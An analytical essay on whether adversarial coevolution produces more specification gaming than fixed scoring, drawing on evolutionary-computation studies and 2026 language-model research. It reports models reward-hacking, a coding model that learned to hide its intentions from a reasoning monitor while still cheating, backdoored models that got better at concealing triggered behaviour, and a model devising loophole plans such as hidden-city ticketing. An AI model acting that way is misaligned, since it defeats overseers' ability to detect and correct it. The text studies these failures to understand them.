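The environments became harder over the run. Mazes gained locked doors whose keys the agent had to find, and simulated streets became full of traffic that braked suddenly or ignored red lights. The latest policy often did worse in earlier environments, but the mix preserved more of the old skills. When Sygkounas and colleagues asked the model to write a policy for the hardest environment without going through the easier ones, it failed every time.

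Both the mix and the latest policy succeeded every time on three standard mazes not used in the search. In an unfamiliar simulated town, the mix averaged 0.71, the latest policy 0.62 and a random choice among all the stored policies 0.13. These averages come from only two runs of the search, so the evidence that the mix generalises better than the latest policy is weak.

### What the successes have in common

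In all these cases, the program could determine whether an answer was right without relying on either contestant. It could check whether a list was in order, count the 1s in a row, or record whether an agent had reached the goal. If that check were faulty, harder tests would not necessarily expose the fault.

The successful methods also limited the reward for hopeless tests. Hillis needed no special rule because a correct sorting network can sort any list. Pagie and Mitchell rewarded a row less for defeating a rule if the row was close to an even split, Dennis and colleagues used regret, and Sygkounas and colleagues excluded impossible environments. A test that a perfect solution could pass can still be too hard for the current candidates, so sorting networks can still become disengaged.

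Varied opponents also seem to help. Pagie and Hogeweg had earlier coevolved rules and rows on a grid, where different kinds of rules and rows could survive in different places. Good rules evolved without mixing, but the populations cycled when Pagie and Hogeweg kept mixing the individuals. Variety was not enough in the mazes, however. Dennis and colleagues also trained a population of agents with a population of minimax adversaries, and the longest mazes those agents learned to solve were no longer than the longest solved by agents trained on random mazes.

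Even with a correct judge, solvable tests and varied opponents, the tests have to match what the designer wants. A sorting network that fails on one list is faulty, so searching for that list serves the designer's purpose. In Pagie and Mitchell's task, the goal was high average accuracy on random rows, and no rule can classify every row correctly. The evolving rows were good at defeating the shortcut, but they were unlike the random rows on which the final rules had to perform.

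## Does adversarial selection produce more gaming than a fixed fitness function?

In Pagie and Mitchell's work, evolving the rows eliminated one shortcut, but the surviving rules did somewhat worse on ordinary rows. An opponent can therefore remove one way of scoring without merit and create another. Whether it makes gaming worse overall depends largely on where the exploitable flaw lies and whether the opponent gains by exposing it.

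### The case for more gaming, and the replies

With a fixed fitness function, creatures can exploit any flaws the designer left in the score and the simulator. A contest can have all of those flaws too, and creatures can also exploit their opponents' weaknesses. Sims's walkers, which had no opponents, could exploit only the physics and the scoring rule. In Miconi and Channon's version of Sims's cube contest, a creature could also win by lying still while misleading sensor readings sent its rival the wrong way.

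However, opponents can adapt to an exploit, unlike a fixed fitness function. A loophole that depends on an opponent's weakness lasts only until opponents without that weakness spread. Adaptation can even make some simulator flaws less useful, as when the hiders in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment locked the boxes that the seekers had been surfing on. But it helps only against exploits that hurt an opponent who can respond, and the seekers could do nothing about hiders who ran away with a box. Neither side has a reason to close a loophole that benefits both, such as when a model writes trivial tests for its own programs. Opponents can also lose a defence, which reopens the loophole.

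Another argument is that relative scores always reward further advantages, whether or not they reflect skill. A sorting network that sorts every list has a perfect score and can't gain from further changes, but a contestant that is ahead today may be behind tomorrow, so it can always benefit from another advantage. If the score depends on the margin of victory, even a contestant that is certain to win gains by winning by more.

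The pressure from an adversary isn't always stronger than the pressure from a fixed score. Sims's formula for the cube contest could never give a creature more than 2 points, while a fixed measure such as the distance travelled in ten seconds has no obvious ceiling. Changing opponents also limit how long selection can work on any one flaw. If a trick against one kind of chaser takes 50 generations to perfect but the chasers change every 20, the trick stays crude. Under a fixed score, selection could have refined it for the whole run. But flaws in the simulator or the scoring rule stay the same when opponents change, so selection can keep working on them.

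Arms races might also drive behaviour to extremes where the measure breaks down, which Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart. One of their examples is an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. An arms race could likewise push simulated creatures to speeds at which the simulated physics is inaccurate.

Fixed scores can also lead to such extremes. Sims's swimmers, which had no opponent, twitched fast enough to break the simulator. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, cites other cases from a list kept by Victoria Krakovna. One program passed a sorting test by returning an empty list, and another deleted the file that contained the correct output.

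The empty list also shows a flaw that an opponent may be unable to fix. If the scoring program checks only whether the output is in order, an empty output passes for any input. Parasites like Hillis's could evolve ever harder lists without exposing this flaw.

### What competition does to a judge's errors

A small model, meant only as an illustration, shows why. Suppose a contestant's score is its merit, *m*, plus an error, *e*, made by the judge. When two contestants meet, the result depends on the difference between their scores:

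(*m*₁ + *e*₁) − (*m*₂ + *e*₂) = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) + (*e*₁ − *e*₂)

Suppose a judge scores each contestant as its merit plus an error, and the higher score wins. An error that affects both contestants equally cancels out, but a difference in their errors counts as much as an equal difference in merit. A contestant with a merit of 4 and an error of 3 therefore beats one with a merit of 6 and no error, by 7 to 6. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm that ranked the two by these scores would make the same mistake, because it would compare the same two numbers. In this model, competition by itself neither adds to the judge's errors nor removes them.

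If the first contestant learns the same trick, it wins 9 to 7, and the contest again favours the better player. Both contestants are now gaming the judge, but the win record would not show this.

Now suppose the opponent can challenge a score. With the same effort, a contestant can gain either 1 point of merit or 3 points of error. The opponent exposes each error with probability *q*, and exposed errors don't count. Gaming then adds 3(1 − *q*) points on average, so improving merit adds more when *q* is above two-thirds. The opponent has a reason to look for errors because removing them improves its own relative score.

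This assumes that someone can settle a challenge correctly. If the same faulty judge rules on challenges, the opponent may gain by making false ones, and the contestants will have a second thing to game.

Exposing errors should matter most when a few of them are very large, because El-Mhamdi and Hoang trace the harmful form of Goodhart's law to such errors. An opponent that earns points for exposing the largest errors would help remove them, but one that earns points only by outscoring its rivals has a reason to exploit them.

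Opponents that choose the tests, such as parasites, can reduce gaming when marking errors favour the hosts but encourage it when the errors go against them. Suppose a faulty marking program accepts any answer to some lists and rejects the correct answer to others. Parasites never score with the first kind of list, so those lists die out and hosts gain nothing from the fault. Lists of the second kind defeat even perfect hosts, so they spread, and a host may gain by giving whatever wrong answer the program accepts. Code-A1 guards against this second fault by running every new test on a correct reference program.

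Competitors may also spread an exploit by copying each other. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates firms that learn, imitate profitable rivals and try to stay just inside the law. When the rules were fixed and written so that computers could apply them, an index of how much conduct lay close to the legal limit rose from 0.367 to 0.411. The same index, based on the regulator's measurements of conduct, rose from 0.281 to 0.403, nearly three times as much. The simulation assumes imitation and does not estimate any real market, but it illustrates how a rise in detected gaming can greatly overstate the rise in actual gaming.

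### Is this adversarial Goodhart?

Adversarial Goodhart requires a regulator and an agent with different goals. In coevolution, the designer is the regulator, and either population could be the agent. The designer wants solutions that work, but a parasite gains when solutions fail. A host gains by passing the current tests, which isn't exactly what the designer wants either. Both populations' goals come entirely from the scores she gives them.

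Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two cases, which differ in where the agent's goal comes from. In adversarial misalignment, the agent already has a goal of its own and takes advantage of the regulator's measure. Manheim gives the example of Enron, which legally manipulated electricity prices. If a power company knows how the market's software sets prices, it can time the maintenance of its plants to move them. In a cobra effect, the regulator creates the incentive herself. If *M* is her measure, then

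agent's new goal = agent's old goal + *M*

An evolved parasite has no earlier goal, so its only goal is its score. On this classification, most failures of coevolution are cobra effects, because the parasites respond to a reward that someone else set up, as the snake breeders did to the authorities' reward.

In the error model, a point of error is worth the same no matter who installed the opponent, but the available remedies differ. Officials could not rewrite Enron's goals, while a designer can lower a parasite's virulence or reward it for regret instead of defeats.

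Language models complicate this because they have habits and preferences from earlier training before any contest begins, so the old goal in the formula may not be empty. For example, a model that reviews papers may favour machine-written ones even though nobody rewarded it for doing so.

Evolved creatures would hardly ever meet the narrower definition in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which requires active manipulation of the proxy. Even the language models in that study were not expected to do this, because they were not powerful enough for adversarial strategies, but the paper describes such manipulation as plausible in later models.

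Some failures of coevolution can occur without conflicting goals. Manheim describes "accidental steering", in which several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. This fits two populations that each become good at one region of a game because the other keeps going there. He also suggests that self-play may be especially prone to a related loop, in which a system's mistaken model of the world produces feedback that reinforces the mistake.

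### When the evaluator learns too

A designer could try to break such a loop by improving the evaluator as the system improves. But in their review *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that when developers repeatedly retrain a model and its evaluator, the two often converge on "shared blind spots" instead of eliminating them. Reward hacking is the usual name for specification gaming by systems trained on rewards.

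The experiments that the review describes are more mixed than the warning:

- Retraining a reward model on new human feedback slowed the overoptimisation of its scores, though the gains shrank with each round and depended on how the developers updated the models.
- Combining several reward models reduced overoptimisation substantially.
- A monitor that read a coding model's written reasoning was good at catching reward hacking. When training began to reward the model for satisfying the monitor, the model learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.
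- Researchers built models that behaved badly only when they saw a trigger, and then trained them on adversarial examples. In some cases, the models became better at recognising the trigger and concealing the behaviour.

The evaluator kept learning in only one of these cases, when it was retrained on new feedback, and the retraining helped. In the monitor and trigger experiments, a model adapted to its overseers, but this isn't evidence that an evaluator acquires the same blind spots as the model it judges.

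None of these examples rewards an evaluator specifically for catching what its predecessor missed. One way to do that is to train or select the evaluator on outputs that an earlier version accepted.

### Reviewers that evolve with writers

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) tried this with programs built around language models. The search edits each program's code and keeps versions that score well. In one experiment, some programs write scientific papers and others review them. One reviewer stays frozen for a while and scores all the writers. A challenger then replaces it if the challenger better matches human accept-or-reject decisions on a separate set of papers. After each replacement, the search discards the old reviewer's scores.

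There is also an adversarial version. The papers that the old reviewer had accepted form a pool, and later reviewers gain by rejecting them. Iacob and colleagues compared several versions of the search, each with a budget of 12,288 evaluations:

| Version | Papers accepted by the run's own reviewer | Reviewer's agreement with human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reviewer | 100% | 78.2% |
| Replaceable reviewer | 89.5% | 91.2% |
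| Replaceable reviewer and adversarial pool | 90.1% | 95.0% |

The fixed reviewer ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's papers, although humans had accepted only half of the papers in the comparison set. This looks like gaming, but nobody asked human experts to read the generated papers, so we can't tell how many deserved rejection. The acceptance rates also come from different reviewers, so comparing them can't show which version produced the best writer.

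In separate runs with another language model, the experimenters had the same four automated reviewers judge papers by writers from both kinds of search. At nearly equal search cost, the reviewers accepted an average of 21.8% of papers from the fixed-evaluator writer and 38.8% from the coevolved one. Excluding the one reviewer that came from the coevolutionary search, the averages are 25.7% and 42.0%, so the advantage doesn't depend on that reviewer. The advantage could still reflect a style that all the language models rate highly.

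The adversarial pool corrected one bias, which was toward machine-written papers. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted these papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. The reviewer selected with the pool accepted 29% to 31% of the coevolved writers' papers and 32% of the human papers. However, on human papers that the search had not used, it agreed with 80% of the decisions, compared with 88% for the best reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search.

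Its scoring rule may explain part of this loss. Half of a reviewer's score depended on its accuracy on papers that humans had accepted, a quarter on its accuracy on papers they had rejected, and a quarter on the share of the pool that it rejected. The pool held papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted, and rejecting them raised the score whether or not that reviewer had been wrong. A reviewer that is right about 80% of human papers and accepts everything in the pool scores 0.6. If it learns to recognise and reject machine-written text, its score rises to 0.85 even though it judges research no better.

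### Results where a true score exists

Iacob and colleagues also tested the method on programming tasks, where the search can run each program to see whether it works. On DeepSWE, a set of long software engineering tasks, the coevolved coder passed 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%) and the coder from the fixed-evaluator search passed 21 (75.0%), a difference of only two tasks. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the coevolved coder passed 119 of 166 tasks (71.7%) and the other coder passed 116 (69.9%).

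These comparisons are unusually relevant because they use an objective held out from both searches. The coevolutionary search used 587 million tokens to produce its best DeepSWE coder, and the fixed-evaluator search used 429 million to produce its own. The fixed-evaluator search then continued to about 2.5 billion tokens without finding a better one.

Even so, the experiment provides little evidence about gaming, because both searches also scored coders on real tests. The coevolved code reviewer only supplied an extra signal, and often a poor one. Every reviewer before the last one accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests, and the best coder appeared before the last reviewer took over. That coder's advantage may have come less from the reviewers' verdicts than from changes to code that coders and reviewers shared. Those changes made up 83% of the accepted code changes.

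In a separate experiment on mathematical proofs, a common panel of automated graders gave the full coevolutionary method an average of 3.60 out of 7 and a control with a fixed evaluator 3.05. The 95% intervals, about 2.6 to 4.7 and 2.1 to 4.0, overlap heavily. Another version without evaluator replacement scored 2.64, so the gap between the two versions without replacement was almost as large as the gap between the control and the full method.

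### Patching a simulated law

The judge in a contest can also change by closing each loophole after someone uses it. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) simulated this process in 72 settings in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They based 32 on real regulations as they stood before institutions closed known loopholes. Another 20 used invented regulations with planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved those regulations into fictional worlds.

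In each setting, a language model reads the rules and scoring criteria and proposes a plan. A second model identifies the plan's actions, works out their consequences, and scores the outcome. Reinforcement learning then trains the first model to produce higher-scoring plans. Nobody tells the first model to look for loopholes. After each round, the system adds new rules to the text that prohibit the successful exploits, and plans that break these rules receive no reward.

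One setting rewarded a traveller for reaching a destination cheaply. The model's plan was to use "hidden city" tickets, where a passenger buys a cheaper flight that connects through the real destination and skips the last leg. The plan included taking carry-on luggage, since checked bags would continue without the passenger, and not linking a frequent flyer account to the booking. Nine of ten later rule changes were meant to close loopholes that the plan used.

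Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three methods that did not train the model, using the same number of attempts. The table gives results for the real regulations:

| Method | Known loopholes found | Strategies that matched a known loophole |
|---|---|---|
| One large batch of attempts, no patches | 53.8% | 84.3% |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 42.8% | 79.3% |
| Evolutionary search over prompts | 53.4% | 78.7% |
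| Reinforcement learning with patches | 61.3% | 90.9% |

A language model matched the strategies to the loopholes, and it agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. Reinforcement learning lost its lead in the fictional worlds, where it found 52.1% of the planted loopholes and the single batch found 60.6%.

Making the penalties 20 times harsher delayed the first successful exploit but had little effect on how many known loopholes the model eventually found.

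In five settings, the experimenters ran 100 rounds instead of ten. Most of the highest scores came early, but the model kept finding loopholes until the end. Many patches banned a visible feature of an exploit but left its mechanism intact. Later plans often reused the same mechanism, worded to comply with the patch, though these plans tended to score low.

Liu and colleagues call this a persistent coevolution of loopholes and patches, but training improved only the model that looked for loopholes. The system wrote patches but was not rewarded for closing a loophole completely or anticipating the next one. The results therefore show the limits of patching after the fact, but not what would happen if selection also favoured better patches.

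The study also can't show whether patching increased gaming, because it included no matching reinforcement learning run with unpatched rules. Among the untrained methods, prompting with patches found fewer known loopholes than a single batch without patches, but the two methods differed in other ways too. Counting loopholes is also a poor way to compare gaming, because under fixed rules a model could use one lucrative loophole in every plan and add only one to the count, while under patching it would have to look for others.

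### What a fair comparison would need

Two earlier studies, one by Pagie and Mitchell and the other by Yo and de Jong, compared searches with equal budgets on the majority task and measured how accurate the resulting rules really were. But both compared ways of choosing tests, and the program that marked the answers was correct, so they can't show what an opponent does when the marking is wrong.

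To measure that, an experimenter could plant known flaws in the scoring while keeping a correct measure that no search ever uses. The majority task would do. The marking program might wrongly accept any answer to rows that contain a particular pattern, and a bug might let a rule alter the row before the program counts the 1s. With the same total computation, including whatever the opponents use, the experimenter could then compare four kinds of search:

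- A fixed set of tests.
- New random tests in every generation.
- Evolving opponents that gain when a rule fails.
- Evolving opponents that gain when they expose a wrongly marked answer, with a correct but costly check to settle each claim.

The random tests matter because changing the tests could stop rules from adapting to a fixed set, even if no opponent chose the new ones. The resource-intensive check must also count towards the budget. Otherwise the last search would get true results without using any of its budget, and an advantage over the others would show very little about the effect of opponents.

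After many runs of each, the experimenter would measure each rule's true accuracy and how much of its score came from the planted flaws. She would need both measurements because a search can produce a poor rule without gaming anything. She would also need to test the rules on opponents from independent runs to detect any that exploit the weaknesses of their own opponents.

The error model predicts that ordinary opponents would do little to stop rules from exploiting the bug, because a rule that uses it can pass any test. They should do better against the lenient marking, since they earn nothing from a row that the rule always passes. If rules in the third search exploited the bug much more than rules given random tests, competition would be causing harm that the model leaves out, and the argument from arms races would be stronger than the replies to it suggest.
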